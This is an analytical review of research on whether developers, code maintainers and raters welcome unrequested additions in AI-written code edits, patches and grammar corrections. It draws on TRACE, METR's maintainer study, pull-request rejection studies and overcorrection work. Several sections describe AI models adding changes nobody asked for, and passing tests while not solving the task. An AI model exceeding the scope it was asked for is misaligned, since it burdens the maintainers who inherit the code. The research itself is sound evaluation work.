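The people who compared padded chat answers had no further use for either answer. Developers who accept code from an assistant have to work with it, so their choices are better evidence of what users want. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* introduced a method called TRACE in March 2026 and used it to compare such choices with those of 13 judges: seven general-purpose models, four models trained to judge, and two reward models. It covers three kinds of task, with about 500 comparisons for each:

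- **Completion:** a model fills in code at the developer's cursor.
- **Chat:** a developer sends a coding request and gets an answer with code and text.
- **Instructed edits:** a developer highlights some code and writes how it should change.

If the researchers are right that AI judges prefer minimal edits while developers also welcome clearer structure, developers would favor some unrequested additions that the judges mark down.

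### What the developers saw

The edit choices come from *EDIT-Bench* by Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), who gave developers a free extension for the code editor VS Code. Two models each rewrote the code a developer highlighted. According to LMArena's *Copilot Arena's Code Editing Leaderboard and Insights*, a post by the same team, the extension showed the two edits side by side in random order, as diffs, which mark the added and removed lines. The developer then picked one or neither. In total, 458 developers accepted 2,672 edits.

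The models could add very little. The prompt limited their output to a rewrite of the selected code, and the median selection was 138 tokens, from files of around 4,500. A model could add an option, check or comment inside the selection, but it couldn't tidy the rest of the file, add a test elsewhere or explain what it had done. In the page-number example, it might have added the page-size option but could not have renamed the helper functions throughout the program.

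It is also hard to tell what the developers were asking for. The median instruction was 34 characters long, and one was just "remove". The people who later wrote tests for that request inferred from the file that the developer probably wanted two broken removal functions fixed.

Developers chose the left edit in 50.8% of votes, the right one in 34.6% and neither in 14.6%. When they preferred one, they picked the left edit nearly 60% of the time. Because the order was random, this bias doesn't favor any one model, but it does make the choices noisier.

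*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed developers two code completions, one above the other, each at most 20 lines long by default. Developers pressed Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and saw which models had written them only after choosing. They took a median of 7 seconds and chose the top completion 86% of the time. The TRACE researchers kept only the cases where the developer chose the bottom completion, because someone who chooses the top one may never have read the other.

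The chat votes come from the public Chatbot Arena. The researchers kept single-message requests for which both answers contained code in the same language, and left out those that mainly asked for an explanation.

None of the three settings required developers to run the code before choosing.

### How TRACE compares developers with judges

TRACE has three steps:

1. **Measure agreement.** Each judge sees the same request, code and pair of outputs as the developer, and picks one. The language-model judges do this twice, with the outputs swapped the second time. Their instructions tell them to ignore length.
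2. **Find the criteria.** GPT-4o describes how the two outputs differ in a sample of pairs, and three engineers explain their own preferences in 30 pairs for each kind of task. A model merges these notes into ten rubric items per task, such as "Brevity and Conciseness".
3. **Compare the weights.** GPT-5.1 decides which output in each pair better satisfies each item, or calls a tie. The researchers then fit one logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's choices. Each item gets a coefficient, which measures how strongly it predicts the choice.

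The main result for each item is the judge's coefficient minus the developers'. For code edits, for example, DeepSeek-R1's difference on "Explicitness and Clarity" was −0.534. If two edits tied on everything except clarity and developers chose the clearer one 60% of the time, the developers' coefficient would be 0.405. The judge's would be 0.405 − 0.534 = −0.129, so it would choose the clearer edit about 47% of the time.

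If developers chose the clearer edit 70% of the time instead, their coefficient would be 0.847, and the judge would choose that edit about 58% of the time. So the same difference could come from a judge that slightly disfavors clarity or from one that favors it, but less than developers do.

### How often judges agreed with developers

The table shows the judge with the highest agreement for each task, counting only comparisons where it kept its choice after the swap. The shares in the third column are calculated from the published accuracy figures. The last column shows how often the majority of a separate group of human annotators picked the same output as the developer.

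| Task | Best judge | Kept its choice after the swap | Agreed with the developer in those cases | Human annotators agreed with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 68.1% | 25 of 30 (83.3%) |
| Edits | Skywork Critic | 57% | 56.1% | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 36% | 67.4% | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |

AI judges did worst on edits. Skywork Critic agreed with developers 56.1% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 62%. That interval doesn't account for its being picked as the best of 13. The two reward models agreed with developers 47.0% and 45.8% of the time, no better than chance.

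People may not be much better than AI judges at predicting another developer's choice. The 66.7% for edits comes from only 30 examples, so its interval of about 49% to 81% includes both chance and the best judge's score. The researchers report that people beat the best judge by 12.4 points in chat, but that comparison counts a judge as wrong whenever it changed its choice after the swap, a test people did not face. Against the 67.4% in the table, people's lead in chat is only 2.6 points.

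The low agreement on edits could mean that judges use the wrong criteria, or that many developers had no strong preference or had reasons nobody else could see in the file. Two edits for the same request differed by a median of only nine lines.

### Where judges and developers differed

The researchers found significant gaps on eight rubric items across the three tasks. The table shows the five they discuss most, along with the individual judges that differed from developers by a statistically detectable amount.

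| Task | Rubric item | Judges that gave it less weight than developers | Judges that gave it more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicitness and Clarity | 5 (−0.50 to −0.92) | 0 |
| Completion | Functional and Logical Alignment | 0 | 4 (+0.52 to +0.69) |
| Chat | Code Explanation and Clarity | 0 | 4 (+0.28 to +0.36) |
| Chat | Domain-Specific Detail and Technical Creativity | 3 (−0.63 to −0.74) | 0 |
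| Edits | Explicitness and Clarity | 2 (−0.43 and −0.53) | 1 (+0.49) |

The gaps between judges and developers are fairly convincing for completion and chat because several judges differ from developers in the same direction. The gap for edits is much less convincing. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave clarity less weight than developers did, but Skywork Critic, the judge that agreed with developers most often, gave it more.

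The researchers found six detectable differences in edits, compared with 16 in completion and 13 in chat. Chance could produce the six in edits, because thirteen judges and ten items make 130 comparisons, and a 5% error rate would produce six or seven false positives.

They also pooled all the judges, which can reveal a small gap that most of them share, and concluded that judges undervalue clarity in edits. But the pooled analysis compares every judge with the same estimate of what developers want, based on about 500 noisy choices. If that estimate happened to overstate how much developers value clarity, all 13 judges would seem to undervalue it.

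### Whether clarity means unrequested work

Even if the clarity gap in edits is real, additions may explain little of it. Edits score higher on this item for "clear, detailed documentation and explicit code elements". The example of a clear edit has a comment and a variable called `active_users`, while the unclear one calls the same variable `a`. A good name for a variable the edit had to create anyway is polish, and only some of the comments would count as additions.

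Some developers had also asked for code comments. Chi and colleagues left such requests out of their EDIT-Bench tests because they considered them stylistic, but TRACE's published filters do not remove votes on them. A developer who asks for comments and picks the better-commented edit is only choosing the edit that did what was asked.

The rubric for edits has other items that are closer to scope:

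- **Instruction Fidelity** rewards following the instructions strictly.
- **Brevity and Conciseness** penalizes superfluous content.
- **Robustness and Error Handling** rewards comprehensive error handling, which is a common addition.
- **Modularity and Abstraction** rewards splitting code into separate parts, which is a common kind of refactor.

If judges wanted minimal edits and developers didn't, judges should give more weight than developers to the first two. No judge differed detectably from developers on either of them, or on robustness. Only Skywork Critic differed detectably on modularity, giving it more weight than developers did (+0.347). The researchers' explanation predicts the opposite, because it says developers are the ones who welcome clearer structure.

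The chat rubric's "Focus and Conciseness" item is an even closer match. It rewards an answer that "emphasizes the requested change only", and its example of a bad answer begins with a full redesign. Again, no judge differed detectably from developers. But 500 comparisons could easily miss a modest gap, so judges and developers may still disagree about additions. The result also doesn't show whether both groups like focused answers or neither does.

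One of the paper's examples also conflicts with the idea that judges want minimal edits. The developer chose the edit with more comments and the judge chose the one with more error handling, so both may have liked additions, but of different kinds.

### Correctness and the model that scored the rubric

The two edits in a pair came from different models, and nobody checked that both worked. Chi and colleagues later wrote tests for 109 of the requests and translated the problems into other languages. The best of 40 models solved only 64.8% of the resulting set. The researchers had deliberately kept harder requests, so the original edits probably failed less often, but many developers must still have been choosing between a working edit and a broken one.

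If models that write clear code also write more correct code, developers could seem to value clarity when they mostly value code that works. The edit rubric has a "Correctness and Precision" item that should help separate clarity from correctness, but GPT-5.1 scored it by reading the code. Jin and Chen found that models often misjudge correctness this way.

*SWE-IF* (2025) found that a score combining whether code works with whether it follows instructions matched human preferences better than the other scores it tested. This is another reason to want a better measure of correctness. If a study of additions measures correctness or instruction following badly, it could credit the additions with an effect that one of them caused.

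GPT-5.1's scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.905 between two runs, but it could have made the same mistakes in both. In one completion example, a developer needed code to count, for each day, how many days in a row a stock price had been no higher than that day's price. One suggestion set the first day's answer explicitly and started its loop on the second day, while the other handled every day in the loop.

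The developer accepted the explicit version, while five of the eight judges that kept their choice after a swap preferred the other. GPT-5.1 rated the explicit version lower on "Functional and Logical Alignment" partly because it strayed from a minimal pattern, although that item is supposed to measure whether code behaves as expected. The judges' apparent concern for working code in completions may therefore partly reflect a preference for short code.

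### Other evidence on comments and length

Mokhova and colleagues test part of the clarity claim more cleanly, because the two programs in each of their commenting pairs were supposed to do the same thing. Four of the five models they compared with experts differed most from the experts' average rating when judging commenting. GPT-5 mini, for example, differed by 2.31 points on a 0-to-5 scale, compared with 1.56 to 1.79 points for complexity, modularity and readability.

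This supports the idea that developers and judges treat comments differently, but these distances don't show which group favors more comments. The experts also disagreed most about comments. When experts are split, their average falls near the middle of the scale, so any model that rates near either end will be far from it.

LMArena found that developers tended to prefer models that wrote shorter edits. This makes it less likely that developers generally welcomed extra code, but the comparison covered only six models, and LMArena acknowledges that the better models may have happened to write less.

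### Why the chat result differs

In chat, judges gave more weight than developers to clear, detailed explanations of code. The researchers summarize this as judges preferring longer explanations and developers preferring shorter ones. This is TRACE's most useful result for studying additions. The researchers had removed most requests for an explanation, so developers hadn't asked for many of the explanations that remained, although some may have been necessary to use the code.

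However, the summary is stronger than the published differences support. The rubric item measures how clear and detailed an explanation is, not its length. A positive difference could also mean that both groups like explanations but judges like them more.

Noise could also create such a difference. Careless votes pull the developers' coefficients towards zero, so a judge that chooses more consistently would seem to give extra weight to anything both groups like. Such noise can't explain why judges gave less weight than developers to domain-specific detail, so at least some of the disagreement in chat probably reflects different priorities.

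The chat result is also somewhat at odds with Maia Polo and colleagues' analysis of votes from the same site. Overall, their AI judges favored long answers less than people did, and the researchers found no significant difference on technical questions. Judges might like explanations without liking length in general, since an answer can also be longer because it contains more code.

Developers could want more documentation in an edit and less explanation in chat without contradicting themselves. A comment stays in the file and helps later readers, while the text around a chat answer is only useful once. But the edit and chat votes came from different people with different requests, and the median chat answer was about ten times as long as the median edit. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the same developers the same fix with an added comment, an added paragraph of explanation,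 or neither.

### What the edit choices support

TRACE gives good evidence that the judges it tested, all from 2025 or earlier, are poor at predicting which edit a developer will choose. It also gives reasonable evidence that judges undervalue explicit code in completions and give extra weight to explanations in chat. The idea that developers like clearer edits more than judges do is plausible but weakly supported.

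Unlike the experiments that inserted functions or logging into code, TRACE never varied an addition by itself, so it does not show that developers welcome unrequested features or refactors, or that judges penalize them. Also, most of the developers were working in their own editors, so they may have minded extra code less than maintainers reviewing a stranger's patch would.

Researchers could study the question more directly with the existing data. For the 109 requests that have tests, they could run those tests on the two edits the developer originally saw, keep the pairs in which both edits pass, and have people mark any unrequested additions. This would hold correctness roughly fixed while using real developers' choices. But even if every pair qualified, one choice per request would give only 109 comparisons, fewer than the 194 needed to detect a 60% preference reliably.

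## Maintainers reviewing AI patches that pass the tests

A software project's maintainers decide which changes enter its code and then look after that code. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, which maintainers can merge, send back for more work, or close. If maintainers merge an unrequested page-size option, they may have to support it for years, so they have more reason to mind such additions than a developer choosing between two edits.

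METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the best evidence on how maintainers judge AI patches that pass the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would merge far fewer AI patches than pass the tests. But its data can't show how often maintainers rejected patches because of unrequested additions.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

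METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The AI patches came from five models, all now more than a year old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged for the same tasks. The counts by model add up to 265 AI patches that passed the tests. The other 31 are probably the failing patches that maintainers reviewed as a check on the tests.

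The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of older versions of each project. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable.

METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not that their own projects had already merged them. METR acknowledges that this blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a merged patch or recognise an AI model's habits. Additions such as redundant comments could be one of those habits, and a maintainer who sees one might guess that AI wrote the patch and review all of it more harshly.

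METR made some kinds of addition less likely to affect the decision by deleting leftover debugging files from the patches and asking maintainers to ignore the projects' testing requirements. The maintainers therefore had little reason to reward extra tests, which Hu found to be the most common extra in agents' patches on this benchmark.

Each maintainer also saw several patches for the same task, spread over separate rounds. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later rounds (p = 0.67). That check would miss it if maintainers judged an 18-line fix more harshly after seeing a 6-line one.

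### The human baseline and the 24-point gap

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged every one. They rated these patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's merge rate by the human one:

**adjusted merge rate = share of tasks for which the maintainer accepts the model's patch ÷ 0.68**

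If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Patches that fail the tests count as rejected. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

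The baseline acceptance rate of 68% is also uncertain. It matches 32 of 47 patches, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 80%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would run from about 15 to 29 percentage points. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its intervals, but the gap is clear with or without it.

The gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so their gaps could reflect either the project's standards or the individual maintainer's strictness.

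METR warns that this is not a fair comparison between people and AI, because human contributors can usually revise a patch after feedback, while the agents had one attempt. In normal use, a maintainer who disliked a page-size option could ask the agent to remove it and then merge the fix. A request for changes is therefore weaker evidence of dislike than a closed pull request.

### Why the rejection reasons don't measure scope

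Maintainers could choose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch touches unrelated code and causes something to break.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, doesn't follow the project's standards, or has a similar problem.

The published chart adds a fourth group for rejections without a recorded category.

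None of these categories covers scope. Suppose a maintainer rejects the page-number patch because it also renames two helper functions. If the renaming breaks a script, the rejection belongs under "breaks other code". If everything still works, it probably goes under "code quality", together with bad formatting and poor variable names. The chart shows only one primary reason per patch, so an addition that was a secondary complaint doesn't appear at all. The study therefore doesn't show whether unrelated or excessive changes caused many rejections or hardly any.

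In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, Simon Ritter of the software company Azul noted that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. That suggests harmful edits to unrelated code were uncommon, but harmless edits could still have been common. METR reports that GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, but verbosity is only one possible reason.

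The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many rejections were for basic functional errors rather than style. A study that uses tests to measure correctness may therefore count two patches as equally correct when only one solves the problem, and a maintainer who prefers the smaller patch may be choosing the one that works.

Researchers could count how many of the maintainers' written comments object to a patch's scope. A stronger test would randomly give each maintainer either an agent's original patch or a copy with the unneeded code removed by Hu's pruning method, which works on this benchmark. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% acceptance would take about 774 reviews, far more than METR's 265.

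### Reasons for closing AI pull requests

Studies of real pull requests use rejection categories more closely related to scope, and few rejections fall into them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests from five coding agents and classified 562 that were still available. Only 24 were rejected for an "unwanted feature", a category that includes excessive or unnecessary changes. Far more were duplicates (142) or closed without meaningful human review (228).

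*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports similarly low figures. Maintainers closed 1.1% of the rejected pull requests because they added no value, and another 1.1% because they didn't fit the community's interests.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied contributions that had annoyed maintainers enough to earn a label. They searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose titles or labels marked them as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, up to July 2026, and recorded the reasons maintainers gave:

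| Reason | Pull requests | Without the two largest projects |
|---|---|---|
| Change too large or too small | 37 | 33 |
| Fixes a problem that never occurs, or adds a feature nobody had discussed | 46 | 35 |
| Adds no value in the maintainer's view | 92 | 73 |
| No reason given | 439 | 100 |

The size category covers about 2% of the pull requests, but it includes changes that were too small as well as too large, so the share that were too large is lower. Most of the flagged pull requests were not large, and the median one changed 37 lines in total. The two largest projects supplied about 42% of the data, so the overall figures partly reflect how those projects handle such contributions.

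The other two categories come closer to describing unrequested work, but they mostly cover pull requests that were unwanted as a whole. A third of the flagged pull requests didn't link to any reported issue. A maintainer who closes an unsolicited feature might still accept a requested fix with a small feature attached.

Low shares also don't mean that maintainers tolerate additions. Some will close a bloated pull request without reading it or giving a reason, and others will ask for the extra part to be removed, then merge the rest. More importantly, all these shares come from rejected or flagged work. If additions appeared in 4% of rejected pull requests but 8% of merged ones, they would be associated with acceptance.

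Ehsani and colleagues compared merged with unmerged pull requests on several measures, of which size is the closest to scope. If one of each were picked at random, the unmerged one would be larger about 58% of the time, with ties split evenly. The difference is modest, and larger pull requests may also attempt harder tasks.

### Reviewing a change whole or in parts

The reviewer of one agent's rejected pull request complained "This is a LOT to review" and asked for smaller pull requests. Di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested whether splitting a change helps reviewers in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. They recruited 28 volunteers: 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students.

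All 28 participants reviewed the same two changes to a Java game of about 3,000 lines. One was a new feature that gave an enemy character its own behaviour, and the other was a refactor that moved a method from the individual enemy classes into the class they share. Half received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. The researchers assigned participants at random within groups of similar experience. Everyone first added three features to the game to learn the code.

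The two changes came to about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted bugs.

| Outcome | One pull request | Two pull requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Only the difference in false alarms, where a reviewer reports a bug that isn't there, was statistically significant, and even that is weak evidence. The published averages and standard deviations imply that six people in the first group and one in the second raised one false alarm each. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The study also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

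The experiment was too small to rule out an effect on finding bugs. Reviewers of the single pull request found on average 0.2 more of the three bugs, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 fewer to 0.8 more. The groups also showed no detectable difference in how well they understood the purpose of the changes.

The materials resemble output B in the page-number example, which combines a feature with a refactor. But both groups had to review all the code, so the experiment measures the effect of splitting a change like output B into two pull requests instead of submitting it as one. It doesn't compare output B with the minimal output A.

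The participants also didn't have to accept or reject anything, but their opinions are more suggestive. Reviewers of the single pull request rated its separation of concerns lower, and one wrote "I would prefer having two pull requests instead of one". The participants didn't maintain the game, and di Biase and colleagues note that core developers might find bundled changes more surprising and reject them.

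This matters for agents because they can often choose how to deliver an extra. If maintainers mainly dislike bundling, an agent could offer the page-size option in a second pull request, but that would annoy them too if they dislike the extra work. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by comparing how maintainers respond to the fix alone, the fix and option together, and the fix and option in separate pull requests.

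### Human and AI authorship

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reported a survey of 239 people with code-review experience, from 31 countries. Respondents said how willing they would be to accept each of eight types of code change without further explanation if it passed the project's automated checks. They answered once for changes written by people and once for changes written by AI. The table shows the percentage who said "likely" or "very likely".

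| Type of change | Human author | AI author | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2 | 73.6 | 12.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4 | 66.9 | 18.4 |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5 | 61.5 | 18.0 |
| Refactor that preserves behaviour | 52.3 | 19.7 | 32.6 |
| Performance | 23.0 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1 | 11.3 | 0.8 |
| Complex new feature | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
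| Security-sensitive code | 8.4 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Refactors had by far the largest drop. Of the 239 respondents, 146 rated the AI version of the refactor lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. Refactors also had the largest proportional fall in odds, which matters because percentages near 50% have more room to fall than those near zero. A likely reason for the drop is that automated checks can't fully confirm that behavior hasn't changed, so reviewers have to rely more on the author.

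These drops measure the effect of who wrote the change, not how much it did. Each question presented the refactor or feature as the change under review, not as an addition to another request. The survey shows that reviewers are warier of a refactor by an AI than one by a person, but it doesn't show that they would reject an AI's fix because it included a refactor.

The drops are also likely to be larger than the true effect of authorship, because the questions about AI always came second and their wording emphasized human explanation more. Rahman and colleagues treat the drops as upper bounds on that effect.

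In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. According to a companion paper to the survey, *Plausible Is Not Enough* by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), the label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions. If unrequested additions make a patch harder to follow, they might help a faulty fix get through review.

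The human column gives a rough idea of which additions reviewers would question most. Most respondents would accept tests or documentation without further explanation, but only 11.7% would accept a complex feature on the same terms. Reviewers might apply similar standards to unrequested additions, though they could be less willing to accept any of them.

About half of respondents (51.0%) said they would put off or skip reviewing a very large AI pull request that wasn't clearly divided into parts, and 77.8% rated appropriate scope as highly or extremely influential when judging an AI pull request from a newcomer. But respondents picked or rated these items from a list, and what they say about scope may differ from how they would treat a working patch that includes a useful option.

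In a preference experiment, an extra comment can make one version look AI-written, even if nobody mentions authorship. Evaluators may then mark that version down because they think an AI wrote it, rather than because of the comment itself. To avoid this confound, the experimenter should tell them that both versions come from the same source.

### Testing expertise and ownership separately

Maintainers usually have both the expertise to judge code and ownership of it, meaning they have to maintain it afterwards, so their decisions can't show which of the two matters. Expertise and ownership could push preferences in opposite directions. An expert may welcome an unrequested page-size option because it is well made, while an owner could agree that it is well made and still refuse it because of the upkeep.

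In their survey, Rahman and colleagues averaged each respondent's drop in willingness over the eight types of change and found almost no correlation with years of code review (0.049, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.17). About a third of respondents reported three years or less of experience, and nearly half reported more than seven. These results make a strong relationship between experience and the reaction to AI authorship unlikely, but experience could still affect how people react to additions.

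Before starting to review an AI pull request, 41.8% of survey respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. In the companion paper, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human one. One respondent wanted to ban unsolicited pull requests because "It is too easy to add features we don't need".

These answers fit the idea that maintainers resist additions because they will have to look after the extra code. But the answers are mostly about whether the submitter will take responsibility. None of these studies compares owners with equally skilled outsiders judging the same addition.

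An experiment could recruit developers with more and less experience, then randomly tell half of each group that they will have to extend whichever version they choose. Those developers would need to do the work afterwards, since imagining ownership may have little effect. If ownership lowered the preference rate for the page-size option from 60% to 50%, detecting the drop would again take about 774 independent judgments. Testing whether the effect of ownership is 10 points larger among experienced developers would take about 3,100.

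The maintainers of scikit-learn and pytest could also each review matched pairs from both projects. Each person would then be an owner in one project and a skilled outsider in the other, which keeps general expertise constant. But owners also know their own project better, which might help them see that an addition is useful or that the project already has it. The experimenter could reduce this difference in knowledge by giving outsiders a short briefing and some practice on the code before they review it.

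## Minimal and fluent corrections of learners' writing

When a learner of English asks an editor to fix the errors in a sentence, the editor can make the smallest change that leaves it grammatical, or do more than was asked and rewrite it so that it sounds natural. Researchers have compared smaller and larger corrections of the same sentences for about a decade.

Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016), in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, give this example:

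| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | From this scope, social media has shorten our distance. |
| Minimal | From this scope, social media has shortened our distance. |
| Fluent | From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us. |

The fluent version makes the same repair as the minimal one, but it also replaces "scope" and "our distance". Those two changes are unrequested if the learner only wanted the grammar fixed, but they look more like implied work if the learner wanted a sentence to hand in, because a native speaker wouldn't use the original wording. *JFLEG* (2017), a collection of 1,511 learner sentences with four fluent rewrites each, also argues for going beyond minimal edits, because they can leave a sentence grammatical but awkward.

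### Two kinds of editing by two kinds of editor

Sakaguchi and colleagues used 1,312 sentences from essays by students in Singapore. Three experts, all of whom co-wrote the study, and 14 screened crowd workers corrected the sentences. Each group produced two sets of minimal corrections, with the fewest changes needed to make each sentence grammatical, and two sets of fluent corrections, with whatever changes would make it read as if a native speaker had written it.

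Crowd workers then ranked six versions of 300 randomly chosen sentences. These were the four new kinds of correction, a correction from the original dataset, and the uncorrected sentence. The instructions asked for a ranking by grammaticality and preservation of meaning, but left "grammaticality" undefined. Two people ranked each sentence, and their 600 rankings yielded 7,795 pairwise comparisons. A rating method called TrueSkill treated each comparison as a match and estimated a score for each kind of version from its wins and losses:

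| Rank | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Expert, fluent | 1.164 |
| 1 (tied) | Non-expert, fluent | 0.976 |
| 3 | Original dataset's correction | 0.540 |
| 4 | Expert, minimal | 0.265 |
| 5 | Non-expert, minimal | −0.020 |
| 6 | Uncorrected | −2.925 |

The kind of editing affected scores much more than the editor's expertise did. Fluent corrections scored higher than minimal ones by 0.90 when experts made them and by 1.00 when non-experts did. Experts outscored non-experts by only 0.19 on fluent corrections and 0.29 on minimal ones. Raters also weren't just rewarding the amount of editing, since the non-experts' fluent versions tied with the experts' even though non-experts made about seven changes per sentence to the experts' four.

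The fluent versions may have been preferred partly because they fixed more errors. In one published example, the non-expert's minimal correction left "Some family may feel hurt" and "such genetic disorder" unfixed. Missed errors are less likely to explain the experts' results, because a second expert checked each expert correction, yet the experts' minimal versions still ranked well below their fluent ones.

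The minimal correction of a sentence is also hard to determine. Two experts wrote identical minimal corrections for only 38.7% of sentences, and in half of those sentences neither had changed anything. Their fluent corrections were identical for 15.3% of sentences.

In a separate test of whether judges' expertise mattered, the researchers had crowd workers rank the outputs of correction systems from 2014 that experts had already ranked. The two overall rankings were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.917). On individual pairs, though, crowd workers and experts agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Within each group, kappa was 0.29. A few dozen judgments from either group would therefore be weak evidence about a particular sentence.

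### Judging whole sentences or individual edits

A rater who reads a finished sentence may not notice how much the editor changed. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, had three native speakers judge the same corrections in two ways. The raters ranked up to five versions of each whole sentence from best to worst. They also judged the individual edits by marking the errors in the original, deciding whether they would want each edit, and checking whether it fixed an error.

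The researchers turned the edit judgments into a score for each version, and ranked the versions by it:

**F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)**

Precision is the share of edits that are valid, and recall is the share of errors that the edits fix. The formula gives precision more weight because benchmarks built on learners' texts treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error (*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, 2025).

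Here is a simplified, made-up example with a sentence that contains two errors:

| Correction | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes both errors | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fixes one error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Fixes both and makes two optional changes, which the rater accepts | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fixes both and makes two optional changes, which the rater rejects | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 |

Judging edits one by one therefore penalises a heavy rewrite only if raters object to its optional changes. Kobayashi and colleagues let their raters accept any edit that improved the text, and the versions with the heaviest rewriting came out on top either way. The study covered 12 AI systems, the uncorrected text, and the minimal and fluent corrections by Sakaguchi and colleagues' experts. These are the TrueSkill scores for four of the versions:

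| Version | Whole sentences | Individual edits |
|---|---|---|
| Human, fluent | 0.992 | 0.679 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.743 | 0.583 |
| Human, minimal | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Uncorrected | −0.992 | −0.797 |

The fluent human version's lead over the minimal one shrank from 0.93 to 0.60 when raters judged individual edits instead of whole sentences. Ties explain some of the drop, since they made up 27% of the edit-based comparisons and 15% of the sentence-based ones. But the lead also fell from 87% to 69% of the gap between the minimal and uncorrected versions.

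This supports the earlier finding with new raters, but the evidence isn't fully independent because the human corrections were the same. GPT-3.5 was the most advanced system in the study, so the rankings of AI systems are now mainly of historical interest.

Rating edits and rating whole sentences gave similar results for whole systems (a kappa of 0.83), but when the same rater judged a pair of sentences both ways, the two verdicts agreed much less (0.36). Raters were more consistent when they repeated the same task (0.61 for edits and 0.71 for sentences), so carelessness can't explain all of the disagreement.

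A student asking whether someone with a hereditary disease should keep it secret or tell their relatives wrote "a secret of infrom their relatives". One system changed this to "a secret or inform their relatives" and the opening "Do" to "Should". Another wrote "a secret from their relatives" and changed "Do" to "Does". A rater accepted every edit in both versions, so they tied for first place. When ranking whole sentences, the rater put the second version last. Together, its edits had changed the student's question.

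The same could happen with a bug fix that includes several additions, so researchers should ask evaluators about the whole output, even if they also ask about each change.

### Overcorrection by language models

Researchers who want minimal corrections call the extra changes overcorrection. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) uses the term for changing text that was already grammatical, for instance to improve its fluency. Its method generates several corrections and keeps only the edits that enough of them share. Like pruning a patch, this removes changes after the model has made them.

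In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) found that leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, overcorrect. When a plain prompt asked for "all grammatical and spelling errors fixed", only about 53% of Gemini's edits on a standard test set matched the human reference correction. This rose to 74% when they asked for minimal edits, added worked examples and a list of 25 error types, and submitted sentences in batches of 15. It rose to 82% when they tuned the prompt further.

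On the development data, telling models to make minimal edits lowered the share of errors they fixed by 6 to 22 percentage points. An experimenter who prompted a model once for a minimal correction and once for a free one to make matched pairs would therefore often compare an incomplete correction with a complete one. Larger batches also lowered an automatic fluency score. Karpo and Chernodub collected no human judgments, so their results don't show which versions people would prefer.

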